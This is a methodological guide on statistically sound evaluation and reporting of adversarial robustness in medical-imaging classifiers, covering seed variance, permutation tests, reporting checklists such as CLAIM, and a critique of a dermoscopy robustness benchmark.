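The estimates are probably also too pessimistic for very accurate classifiers. Two methods with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be correct on at least 89% of images, so 67% is impossible. In such cases, the analysis uses the nearest possible value, here 89%. This implies that the two methods never fail on the same image, although real networks often fail on the same difficult images. With 500 test images, this assumption gives a 25% probability of a false claim. If the methods disagreed on 5% of images instead of 11%, the probability would be 16%, still well above the 5% threshold, so the main finding probably still holds.

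### The part of the error that more images can't remove

The analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues covers only chance in the choice of test images. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between training runs. For one run of each method, the squared standard error of the difference becomes

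$$SE^2=SE_{\text{images}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

where δ_A and δ_B are the run-to-run standard deviations of the two methods. A larger test set reduces the first term but leaves the other two unchanged. With standard deviations of 1 point, the error therefore can't fall below √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points, however many images the authors test. Averaging m runs of each method divides the last two terms by m, so five runs reduce this limit to √(2/5) ≈ 0.6 points.

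The table applies the formula to two methods whose networks disagree on 15% of the test images. All errors are in percentage points. The last column is slightly too high, because averaging runs also reduces some of the error from the images.

| Test images | Error from images alone | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
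| Unlimited | 0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

With 500 images, most of the error comes from the test set, so extra runs help only a little. With 4,000 images, five runs cut the error by about 40%.

In their simulations, Sanchez and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 point for both methods, around the middle of the published values they collected. Improvements of about 1 point were then very likely to be false claims at any test-set size. The simulations assume that the seeds affect the two methods independently and that scores are roughly normal, and for classification they use the spread of AUC as a stand-in for the spread of accuracy.

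A more serious problem is that the standard deviations come from test sets of only a few hundred cases. Much of the variation between runs may be luck with borderline images, as Jordan found on CIFAR-10. The formula's first term already includes that luck, so using a standard deviation taken directly from a small test set counts it twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate false claims on large test sets.

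They did not attack any networks, and neither did Christodoulou, Bosma, Åkesson and their colleagues. Their formulas and tests also work for robust accuracy, but the spread has to be measured on attacked networks. If two methods both vary as little between seeds as that of Cho and colleagues, the difference between single runs has a standard error of only about 0.22 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, which is within the range that Rodriguez and colleagues found for ordinarily trained ResNets under attack, the standard error would be 6.3 points even with five runs per method.

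### A permutation test over runs

If two methods produce the same distribution of scores, it doesn't matter which runs carry which method's label. A permutation test reassigns the labels in every possible way and recalculates the difference between the means each time. The two-sided p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

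Suppose a new defence has robust accuracies of 45.2%, 46.1%, 46.5% and 47.0% in four runs, and the baseline has 44.0%, 44.3%, 44.6% and 45.5%. The means are 46.2% and 44.6%, a difference of 1.6 points. There are 70 ways to divide the eight scores into two groups of four. Only one gives the new defence a larger lead, by swapping its 45.2% for the baseline's 45.5%. That division, the real one and their mirror images are the four out of 70 with a difference of at least 1.6 points in either direction, so p = 0.057.

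If the weakest run of the new defence had scored 45.6%, all four of its runs would have beaten all four baseline runs, and p would be 2/70, or 0.029. With four runs per method, p is below 0.05 only when every run of one method beats every run of the other.

| Runs per method | Possible divisions | Lowest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

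With three training runs per method, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.10, even if the methods' scores are 20 points apart. A t-test can, but it assumes that the scores are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to confirm that.

Bosma and colleagues recommend the permutation test and checked it in 30,000 simulated comparisons, each between two sets of ten runs of the same method. It gave p < 0.05 in 4.7% of them, close to the correct 5%. They used simulations because retraining enough real networks would have taken too much computation. In theory, the test is also valid when the two methods have identical score distributions. It can be less accurate if their means are equal but one method's scores vary much more. Using the same number of runs for both methods limits this problem.

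### New patients as well as new seeds

A permutation test over runs treats the test images as fixed, so a significant result is evidence that the difference would reappear with new seeds on those images. The difference might still disappear with other patients, especially if the test set is small.

Authors can account for variation in both patients and training runs by bootstrapping them together. They resample the patients with replacement, do the same separately for each method's runs, and recalculate the difference in robustness from the stored results. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms a 95% bootstrap interval.

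*Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a segmentation study with three seeds per model, computes some of its intervals by resampling both images and seeds. As a further check, it groups 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences and resamples whole sequences, since frames from one video resemble each other. Three seeds are few for resampling, which underestimates the variance between runs by a third on average with three runs and by a fifth with five.

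The choice of training data can reverse which of two methods scores higher. *MIRTO* (2026) compares methods for finding abnormalities in brain MRI. REFLECT scored 4.2 Dice points below UCCD when both trained on one collection of healthy scans, but 10.0 points above it when both trained on another. Both differences were statistically significant. Repeating the training with many seeds on a single collection would not have revealed the reversal, so authors should either name the training set in their claim or repeat the comparison on another one.

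### When to match seeds

Researchers can give both methods the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. This reduces the error if a seed that suits one method also tends to suit the other. The variance of one paired difference is

$$\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2-2\rho\,\delta_A\delta_B$$

where ρ is the correlation between the methods' scores over the seeds. A positive correlation is plausible if the methods share the same network, initial weights and data order and differ only in the training loss. If the networks have different designs, the same seed produces unrelated weights. Even with the same design, an extra random draw in one method's training attack can change everything drawn afterwards. Authors can prevent this by using separate random-number generators for the initial weights, the data order and the attack.

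When the data split changes between runs, both methods should use the same split in each run, because a difficult split lowers both scores. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026), a medical segmentation study with ten runs per method, uses the same splits for all methods and applies paired t-tests. All of its variants differed significantly from the baseline, but the direction of the difference varied.

The permutation test for matched runs flips the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models, uses this test with training seeds as the units. For the test to be valid, the two scores in a pair must be interchangeable if there is no effect, or the differences must be independent and symmetric around zero. The paper notes that equal means are not enough.

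Like the Wilcoxon test, the matched permutation test needs at least six pairs to give p < 0.05. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a plant-disease classifier, had higher accuracy than six pretrained networks on all five matched seeds, with average leads of 0.33 to 0.61 points. However, a rank test on five pairs could not give a significant result. An unpaired permutation test could have reached p = 0.008 if every AgroVisNet run had also beaten every run of the baseline. With only five runs per method, the unpaired test is therefore often the better choice, but authors need to choose the test before they see the scores.

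### Equal tuning effort

No significance test can correct for a badly tuned baseline. Suppose the true robust accuracies of different training settings have a standard deviation of 2 points. A team that finds the best of 32 settings for its own method gains about 4 points over a typical setting. If it runs the baseline with one arbitrary setting, the 4-point lead will reappear with every new set of seeds. A permutation test will then correctly detect a difference, even though that difference comes from the search over settings rather than the defence.

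Each method should get the same number of settings to try, or the same amount of computing time if one takes much longer to train. Both should use the same validation patients, validation attack and checkpoint rule. When Rice and colleagues stopped both TRADES and plain PGD training near their peak robustness, the apparent advantage of TRADES disappeared. Settings published for everyday photographs need tuning again on medical images, for both the baseline and the new defence.

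Small validation sets make even equal tuning unreliable. *MIRTO* tested selecting training data separately for each of its four methods, using 24 validation subjects. Across repeated samples of those subjects, no combination of choices came up more than 37.5% of the time. Where methods can reasonably share a choice, it is better to use the same one for all of them.

### The size of the difference

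With enough runs, even a difference of 0.1 points can be significant, so authors should report the mean difference and its interval alongside the p-value. For n runs of each method, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B\;\pm\;t_{2n-2}\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}}$$

For the earlier example of four runs against four, this gives 1.6 ± 1.2 points. The interval excludes zero, but the permutation test gave p = 0.057. The results differ because the interval also assumes normality. Authors who calculate both should say in advance which one they will base their conclusion on.

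Another useful effect size is the probability that a new run of one method beats a new run of the other. In the example, the new defence wins 15 of the 16 possible pairings, or 94%. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that a threshold of 75% separated benchmark fluctuations from published improvements in five case studies. If scores are normal, the probability is

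$$P(A>B)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2}}\right)$$

If the true difference is 1 point and both standard deviations are 1 point, the better method has a 76% chance of scoring higher when each method is trained once. This just passes the threshold, but the better method would still lose about a quarter of these comparisons.

*Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) extends the idea to three ways of training a segmentation network. It runs each one five times, forms all 125 combinations of one result per method, and counts how often each method comes first. The combinations all come from the same 15 runs, so they describe the results well but can't be treated as 125 independent observations in a test.

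Authors should give the difference between methods in percentage points and, where possible, as a number of patients, because the probability of winning doesn't measure medical importance. A method that always wins by 0.2 percentage points has a 100% probability of winning. *DiffusedSplitFed* reports Cohen's d_z, the mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This can also be large when the gain is tiny, if the differences vary little.

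Setting a minimum difference in advance makes the decision clearer. *Rethinking Diffusion Segmentation* (2026) compares ten matched seeds and counts a loss of performance only if the evidence shows that it exceeds a margin based on the reference method's run-to-run variation. For a medical defence, a margin based on missed diagnoses would be more meaningful, because more variation between runs doesn't make a method clinically acceptable.

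### Testing every class

Comparing class-wise metrics may take more runs than comparing accuracy. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* reports standard deviations of 3.4 points for accuracy and 4.5 points for recall on clean images across five retrained networks. If two methods both varied this much, five runs of each would give 95% intervals of about ±5.0 points for the difference in accuracy and ±6.6 points for the difference in recall.

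Testing many classes also increases the risk of false alarms. If the methods are identical, seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. Holm's correction reduces this risk by comparing the lowest p-value with 0.05/7, the next lowest with 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applies the correction within each of seven groups of related tests. For a defence, the tests of all classes under one attack would make a natural group.

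The correction can make a significant result impossible if there are too few runs. With five runs per method, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/7, or 0.0071. No difference would be significant, even if every run of the new defence beat every run of the other method in all seven classes. Six runs per method are enough to avoid this.

A permutation test of the largest difference also works with five runs. Each time researchers reassign the runs, they recalculate the difference for each class, divide it by that class's standard error, and keep only the largest absolute value. They then compare each class's observed absolute value with these maximums. Each run's results for all classes stay together, so the test accounts for the correlation between classes. The lowest possible p-value remains 0.0079.

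Authors who name one class before training, such as melanoma, need only one test for it and can treat the other classes as exploratory. They should still report the interval for the change in recall, because a non-significant fall isn't evidence that the defence is safe. If melanoma recall changes by −2 points with an interval of ±6.6, the defence could have reduced it by as much as 8.6 points. To claim that the defence does no serious harm, the authors would have to state the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the interval excludes any larger loss.

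## Write the report: what guidelines ask and what they leave out

Readers can check a robustness claim only if the paper gives the score of every run and the errors in every class. Medical-imaging papers rarely do, and the field's main guideline, CLAIM, doesn't fully require it. This 44-item checklist for studies of AI in medical imaging covers model selection, uncertainty and confusion matrices, but it has no item on seeds, repeated training or adversarial attacks. Authors can supply the missing information in a short report of eight items, most of which need no extra training runs.

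### What papers report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues) reviews 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. The last four rows below are counts from its list of papers.

| Feature of the study | Papers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Only one chest X-ray dataset | 16 |
| Only two classes | 9 |
| Only one network architecture | 9 |
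| An attacker with limited knowledge of the network | 5 |
| A strong defence | 2 |
| Accuracy among the metrics | 10 |
| AUC among the metrics | 5 |
| Success rate among the metrics | 4 |
| Confusion matrix among the metrics | 1 |

Fourteen papers used PGD or another potentially strong attack, but with few steps and small budgets. Only one paper, by Hirano and colleagues, is listed with a confusion matrix. Its matrices showed that two networks with nearly equal failure rates made opposite errors.

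The review has no column for seeds or training runs, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 16 teams repeated their training. Ghamizi and colleagues also ran their own experiments and concluded that robustness differs greatly between datasets. For the individual datasets, they used published weights for only one network per dataset, so part of the difference could come from the seed.

They argue that accuracy and success rate suit chest X-rays badly. One X-ray can show several diseases, and confusing two diseases with the same treatment does less harm than confusing two with different treatments. They propose k-accuracy, the overlap between the k most probable labels in the reference y and in the network's prediction ŷ:

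$$\mathrm{acc}_k=\frac{\left|\mathrm{top}_k(y)\cap\mathrm{top}_k(\hat y)\right|}{k}$$

If two of the network's top three findings are also in the reference's top three, the image scores 67%. Authors who use this measure need to state how they break ties, because on an X-ray with a single finding, every other reference label is zero and the choice of second and third place is arbitrary.

Segmentation papers also report little about uncertainty. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than half (54.8%) gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but 61.7% of those didn't explain how they computed it. Even so, 83.3% of the papers claimed to outperform the state of the art.

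For 77 papers, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the missing confidence intervals from the mean Dice score and the number of test images. The median interval for the best method was 3 points wide, while its median lead over the second-best was 1 point. In 64.9% of the papers, the second method's mean lay inside the first method's interval. The two methods may still differ, because both use the same test images and the difference between them can be much more certain than either score. The intervals leave out variation between training runs.

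MICCAI already had a reproducibility checklist with an item on "central tendency (e.g., mean) & variation (e.g., error bars)", but many authors evidently didn't follow it.

Compliance with CLAIM is patchy too. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) combines the results of earlier reviews, which scored 421 studies against the checklist's 2020 version. The median study met 68% of the applicable items. At least half of the studies left out the uncertainty of their metrics, the precision of their diagnostic estimates, and an analysis of misclassified cases. Compliance was higher after CLAIM appeared than before, but it did not rise further with publication year. The true gaps may be larger, because partly reported items counted as reported. A more recent dental review, *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*,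 also found few robustness analyses and uncertainty estimates.

### What CLAIM covers

*Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti et al., 2024) is the current version of the checklist, published after two survey rounds with a panel of 72 specialists. Under it, authors should describe how they selected "the best-performing model among all the models trained" (item 26), give the uncertainty of their metrics, for example as a standard deviation or a confidence interval (item 29), and include a confusion matrix with counts for every classification task (item 39).

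A paper can satisfy all three items and still tell readers little about a training method. Suppose a team trains ten networks and keeps the one with the best validation score. It describes this rule, computes an interval by resampling the test images, and prints the network's confusion matrix. The interval applies only to that network, and readers don't know how the other nine did. The team could present this network's score as typical of its method without violating any of the items.

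Item 26 even makes a single network the default, since authors must justify selecting more than one. Authors who report five runs can explain that they are describing a training method.

Item 30 comes closest to filling the gap, since it covers the "robustness or sensitivity of the model to various assumptions or initial conditions". Initial conditions could include the random starting weights, and robustness could include resistance to attacks, but the item mentions neither. A team could satisfy it by testing one network on images with ordinary noise added.

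In CLAIM, Tejani and colleagues also discourage the term "validation", because medical readers may take it to mean a test against the truth. They prefer "tuning" for the data used to choose settings. Authors writing for a radiology journal should call their validation set a tuning set, or define "validation" once.

### Other guidelines and the EU AI Act

The right guideline depends on the type of study, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns against treating guidelines as interchangeable. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. According to Vangala and colleagues, it covers the evaluation data, discrimination, calibration, thresholds and uncertainty. *Metrics reloaded* also advises reporting metrics for each class.

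In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it includes adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the article's robustness provisions contain no parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. Article 15 therefore doesn't specify which perturbation budget a manufacturer should test, how many networks it should train, or how far the recall of melanoma may fall.

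The Act leaves such details to technical standards. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the EU had adopted one international standard on robustness, which gives only an overview of assessment methods for neural networks. It defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no image classifier could do. Tamponi and colleagues recommend that developers specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. For a skin classifier, developers might specify melanoma recall under pixel changes of up to 4/255.

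An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is intended for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Seven details from a pneumonia study

Vangala and colleagues recommend that seven details accompany every headline score, and they measured an effect for each on the Guangzhou chest X-rays.

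| Detail | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Test split | A classifier using only file properties had a balanced accuracy of 99.2% within the training pool and 49.6% on the official test set |
| Whether the pretrained layers were frozen or trained further | AUC changed by 0.044 on average and by up to 0.103 |
| Decision threshold and how the authors chose it | Balanced accuracy changed by 9.0 points on average |
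| A metric that exposes class imbalance | Always predicting pneumonia gives 62.5% accuracy |
| Where the authors fitted the calibration | Calibration made the probabilities less accurate in 9 of 26 runs |
| Uncertainty or a paired comparison | The 95% interval for one network's AUC was about ±0.02 |
| A check for differences between training and test images | A classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of 0.697 |

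The classifier used image dimensions, file size and compression settings but no anatomy, and it predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly within the training pool. Pooling this collection and splitting it at random may therefore reward networks for recognising how the images were stored. Robust accuracy on such a split could partly measure how robust that shortcut is.

The evidence on frozen layers is weaker. Vangala and colleagues conclude that whether to freeze layers matters more than which pretrained network is used. But the average change in AUC is only about half the range across the networks in their main table. They also don't report how much the frozen networks' results vary across seeds.

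The seven details don't include the number of runs, although the study shows why it matters. Nine classifiers with three seeds each make 27 runs, but the calibration result covers 26. A list of failed or excluded runs would show what happened to the missing one.

### A checklist for seizure detectors

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) provides a model card and a checklist for software that detects epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Its framework adds noise, equipment faults and FGSM or PGD perturbations to the recordings. It saves each experiment's settings and scores as one row in a file, which authors submit with the model card. The checklist includes "the exact number of training and evaluation runs", the item missing from CLAIM.

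A table with a row for each experiment lets readers notice odd results that an average over all types of noise can hide. In the demonstration by Mohammadi and Zarei, simulated noise from poor electrode contact left every score unchanged, whether its strength was 25 or 200 microvolts. The detector found 195 seizures each time. Either the detector filters out this kind of noise completely, or the noise never reached it.

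The model card has this weakness. It summarises all adversarial experiments by the average of their lowest scores and the average of their highest. Suppose that sensitivity ranges from 40% to 57% under FGSM and from 4% to 55% under PGD, depending on the budget. The card would show 22% to 56%, omitting the worst result, 4%. For image classifiers, authors should give the result at each budget.

The next table compares CLAIM with the two proposals.

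| Topic | Tejani and colleagues (CLAIM) | Vangala and colleagues | Mohammadi and Zarei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | No item | No item | Exact number of training and evaluation runs |
| Run selection | Method and metrics for selecting the final model (item 26) | No item | Selection method for settings, but not for runs |
| Class-wise results | Confusion matrix (item 39) | A metric that exposes class imbalance | Sensitivity, precision, F1 and false alarms per day |
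| Uncertainty | Standard deviation or confidence interval (item 29) | Uncertainty or a paired comparison | No item on intervals or spread between runs |
| Adversarial tests | No item, though item 30 covers robustness in general | No item | A separate column on the model card |

None of the three requires the score of every run or a confusion matrix under attack.

### A minimum report

Eight items give readers enough to understand a robustness claim and check it:

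1. Whether the claim is about a trained network or a training method.
2. The threat model and attack settings, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack.
3. The number of runs trained, including search runs, failed runs and any that the authors left out.
4. The rule for choosing settings, checkpoints and runs, and the data used for each choice.
5. The score of every final run.
6. Confusion matrices for clean and attacked images.
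7. The comparison test, with the size of the difference and its interval.
8. The predictions for each image in each run, as a file that others can download.

Authors can repeat a run that fails because of a power cut, since the failure is unrelated to the method. If a run fails because training became unstable, that failure is a result, and the run's score belongs with the others.

The following example is for a fictional defence, D, that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. **All its numbers are invented.** The test set has 400 benign and 100 malignant images, each from a different patient.

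| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Training method: on this test set, D gives a higher balanced accuracy under attack than plain adversarial training |
| Threat model and attack | Every pixel may change by up to 4/255, and the attacker knows the weights. Four attacks: self-adjusting PGD on the cross-entropy loss and on the difference between the two outputs (100 steps, 5 restarts each), FAB, and Square Attack (5,000 tries). An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The decision threshold is 0.5 |
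| Runs trained | 27: for each method, 8 search runs and 5 final runs, plus one run of D that a power cut ended at epoch 12. The team restarted it with the same seed |
| Selection | Settings and checkpoints: highest balanced accuracy under 20-step PGD on 300 tuning images from other patients, with ties going to the earliest epoch. Final runs: no selection |
| Scores and confusion matrices | All ten final runs, in the next table |
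| Comparison | Permutation test chosen before training, p = 0.008. D leads by 2.9 points. 95% interval: 1.9 to 3.9 for new seeds on the same images, −1.1 to 6.9 for new seeds and new patients |
| Released files | Clean and attacked predictions for every image and run, and the weights of all ten networks |

The run table gives the number of correctly classified images in each class. With two classes, these counts determine the whole confusion matrix. For example, under attack, D with seed 1 detected 58 of the 100 cancers and missed 42, and it raised 128 false alarms on the 400 benign images.

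| Method and seed | Clean, benign correct | Clean, malignant correct | Attacked, benign correct | Attacked, malignant correct | Balanced accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, 1 | 348 | 82 | 272 | 58 | 63.0 |
| D, 2 | 352 | 80 | 280 | 55 | 62.5 |
| D, 3 | 344 | 84 | 264 | 62 | 64.0 |
| D, 4 | 356 | 79 | 284 | 53 | 62.0 |
| D, 5 | 350 | 80 | 276 | 57 | 63.0 |
| Plain, 1 | 340 | 84 | 240 | 60 | 60.0 |
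| Plain, 2 | 344 | 83 | 248 | 59 | 60.5 |
| Plain, 3 | 336 | 86 | 232 | 63 | 60.5 |
| Plain, 4 | 338 | 85 | 236 | 61 | 60.0 |
| Plain, 5 | 342 | 82 | 244 | 57 | 59.0 |

Every run of D has a higher balanced accuracy under attack than every run of plain adversarial training, but the whole gain comes from benign images. Mean recall under attack rises from 60.0% to 68.8% for benign lesions and falls from 60.0% to 57.0% for malignant ones. The 95% interval for the change in malignant recall runs from −7.2 to +1.2 points, so D could be missing noticeably more cancers. Clean recall shifts the same way, which suggests that D may simply predict "benign" more readily. The authors should repeat the attack with both methods' thresholds set to the same clean sensitivity on the tuning images.

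A conventional paper might have reported only D's best accuracy under attack, 67.4%, next to a baseline of about 60%. That score comes from seed 4, the run of D that missed the most cancers under attack.

Many readers will see only the abstract, so it needs the main qualifications too. In this example, it could read: "Over five training runs, balanced accuracy under attack was 62.9% (standard deviation 0.7), compared with 60.0% for plain adversarial training. Under attack, the networks found on average 57 of 100 malignant lesions, compared with 60 for plain adversarial training." The two tables can go in a supplement, which CLAIM allows when a description is too long for the paper.

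### The file of predictions

The most useful item for other researchers is probably the file of per-image predictions. In the example, it would have 10,000 rows, with one row for each network's output on the clean and attacked versions of each image (500 images, two versions, ten networks). Each row needs a patient code, the true class, the method, the seed, the network's output, and the attack that succeeded, if any.

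Readers can use this file to calculate how often two networks fail on the same images. They can also compute a metric missing from the paper, resample patients and runs together, or estimate how much of the spread between runs comes from chance on borderline images. They need the weights to test another decision threshold or a stronger attack.

Vangala and colleagues show that this is practical. They stored the outputs for every case and run, so they can recompute their metrics, intervals and tests without retraining. A hospital that can't release its images may still be able to release coded predictions, though it should check that the codes don't identify patients.

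### A reduced version for expensive models

The strongest reason not to repeat adversarial training is the computing it requires, but 16 of the 27 runs in the example were used to search for settings. Trying three settings per method instead of eight would reduce the planned runs from 26 to 16 and keep all ten final runs.

Some teams can't do even that, for instance because their network is very large. They can still complete most of the report, but they can claim only what their runs support.

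| Affordable training | What the report has to state | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the new method, compared with a published network | One run, with intervals for new patients only | One network is more robust than the other |
| One run of the expensive first stage, then five seeds for the final stage | Which stage the authors repeated | The final stage gives this mean and spread from this starting network |
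| Three full runs per method | All six scores, without a claim of significance from a permutation test | A rough estimate of the difference between the methods |

The second option suits networks that start from compute-intensive pretraining, and D'Amour and colleagues used it for their diabetic retinopathy networks. It misses any variation from the pretraining itself. Authors can also repeat the training with a smaller network. If the smaller network's results vary widely between seeds, a single run of the large one deserves less trust. Low variation in the smaller network doesn't make a single run of the large one reliable, because the large network may vary more.

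Attacks can also require a lot of computation. Mohammadi and Zarei offer a reduced mode that tests a detector on only ten patients, with the same perturbations and scoring rules as the full version, but they recommend the full version for final results. The reduced mode takes the first ten patients in folder order. This prevents authors from choosing convenient cases, but folder order may be related to the hospital or the date. Drawing a random sample before the attack avoids both problems.

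For a test set with 10,000 benign and 100 malignant images, authors could attack all 100 malignant images and a random 400 of the benign ones. If robust recall on benign images is 70%, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points. Balanced accuracy needs no correction for this sampling, but overall accuracy does, because malignant images make up 20% of the sample and only about 1% of the test set.

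Authors can save time by running the fastest attacks first, but they should not substitute weaker attacks. They should record any shortcut in the report. CLAIM lets authors mark an item "No" and explain why, so a team that trained only once can state how much compute a run takes and limit its claim to the network it tested.

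## Judge a paper that gives one run and one accuracy

When a paper reports a single accuracy from a single training run, readers who know the class sizes can still work out the lowest recall that the accuracy allows, compare the accuracy with that of a model that ignores the images, and estimate part of the uncertainty. Many papers also report a second metric. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 72.4% of the classification papers from MICCAI 2023 report accuracy and 41.5% report F1, but only 35.0% report sensitivity and 8.9% balanced accuracy. With two classes, accuracy and F1 are usually enough to recover the confusion matrix.

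### The lowest recall an accuracy allows

Let a be the accuracy and p the share of test images in the largest class. The worst case for the other classes is that the network gets every image of the largest class right. Those images contribute p to the accuracy, so only a − p comes from the others, which make up 1 − p of the test set. The average recall on the remaining images is therefore at least

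$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{a-p}{1-p}\right)$$

In the skin-lesion test set of Hirano and colleagues, 67% of the images show common moles, so a model that always answers "mole" would have an accuracy of 67%. A model with 74% accuracy on that set could have an average recall as low as 21% on all other lesions.

The bound also holds for robust accuracy and robust recall. By the same argument, the minimum recall for a class that makes up a share π of the images is 1 − (1 − a)/π, or zero if that is negative. If 10% of the images show melanoma, a network with 74% accuracy could miss all of them.

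Clean results can tighten the bound, because an image that withstands an attack must also be classified correctly without one. The p in the numerator becomes pR, where R is the clean recall of the largest class. With R = 90%, the guaranteed robust recall in the example rises from 21% to 42%.

### Recovering a confusion matrix

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, point out that a two-class confusion matrix has only two unknown counts once the class sizes are known. If E is the number of errors, which follows from the accuracy, the number of diseased images that the network found is

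$$TP=\frac{E\cdot\mathrm{F1}}{2(1-\mathrm{F1})}$$

The result must be a whole number, apart from rounding in the published scores. The remaining cells follow by subtraction.

The same reasoning can expose impossible results. *mlscorecheck* (2023) describes software that searches for a confusion matrix compatible with all the reported scores. If none exists, either the scores or the assumed test set must be wrong. Fazekas and Kovács checked seven influential skin-lesion papers this way. Two passed every check, and three had a few impossible sets of scores, possibly because of typing errors. In the sixth paper, all 20 sets were impossible. In the seventh, four of eight were, apparently because of an unusual weighting.

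Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so a reader can check without software that it lies between them.

### A dermoscopy benchmark

In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) compare five network designs on 3,297 skin images. They trained each design once normally and once with ten-step PGD at 2/255, then attacked the networks at 4/255 on 660 held-out images. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, scored 73.79% under the strongest attack, 26.8 points ahead of second-placed DenseNet121.

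The paper lists its main training and attack settings and uses the same ones for every design. It reports clean accuracy, F1 and AUC alongside three attack results. It acknowledges that each result comes from a single run because repeated runs would have taken too much computing, and it calls for tests with several seeds.

The paper gives no seeds and no rule for choosing a checkpoint. It calls the attack AutoAttack, but the settings list only two of the four component attacks, APGD-CE and Square. Of the two missing attacks, FAB can run on a two-class network and the other can't. The paper prints confusion matrices only for the ordinarily trained networks, and it gives class sizes for the whole collection (1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant) but not for the test set.

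If the test set has the same proportions, it contains about 360 benign and 300 malignant images. A model that always answered "benign" would then score 54.5%, more than DenseNet121's 46.97% under attack. For ConvNeXt, the basic bound guarantees that at least 42% of the malignant images are still classified correctly under attack.

For the adversarially trained networks, the next table gives the counts that the clean F1 scores imply, alongside the published accuracies in percent. The last column is the combined result for APGD-CE and Square.

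| Network | Cancers found, of 300 | Benign correct, of 360 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74 | 323 | 60.15 | 82.73 | 66.21 | 27.88 |
| DenseNet121 | 112 | 351 | 70.15 | 85.61 | 64.70 | 46.97 |
| MobileNetV2 | 109 | 354 | 70.15 | 66.36 | 19.85 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 250 | 57 | 46.52 | 80.76 | 46.06 | 7.42 |
| ConvNeXt | 262 | 281 | 82.27 | 81.21 | 78.64 | 73.79 |

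The published scores of all ten networks, including the ordinarily trained ones, match whole-number counts. The scores can all be correct only if the test set contains between 279 and 306 malignant images, so 300 is a good estimate.

ConvNeXt does well on this check. It classified 487 images correctly under attack. At most 281 of those can be benign, so it still detected at least 206 of the 300 cancers (69%). Its recall under attack is at most its clean recall of 87%.

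The other networks made serious errors on clean images. ResNet-50 detected only 74 of the 300 cancers, and EfficientNet-B2 classified 303 of the 360 benign lesions as malignant. Three of the networks also scored 15 to 34 points higher under FGSM than on clean images. An attack should cause errors, so either FGSM failed badly or the networks processed the clean and attacked images under different conditions. The paper doesn't explain the higher scores.

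One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network using statistics gathered during training. If those statistics come from adversarial images, they may not suit clean ones. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that medical networks trained best with separate batch normalisation for real and adversarial images. Of the five designs, only ConvNeXt doesn't use batch normalisation. This explanation is unproven, but if it's right, the benchmark's ranking partly reflects how well each design suited the training procedure.

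### The interval and a borrowed spread

ConvNeXt classified 487 of 660 images correctly, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 70.3% to 77.0% for its accuracy. The uncertainty in a claim about the ConvNeXt design is at least this large, because the interval leaves out variation between training runs.

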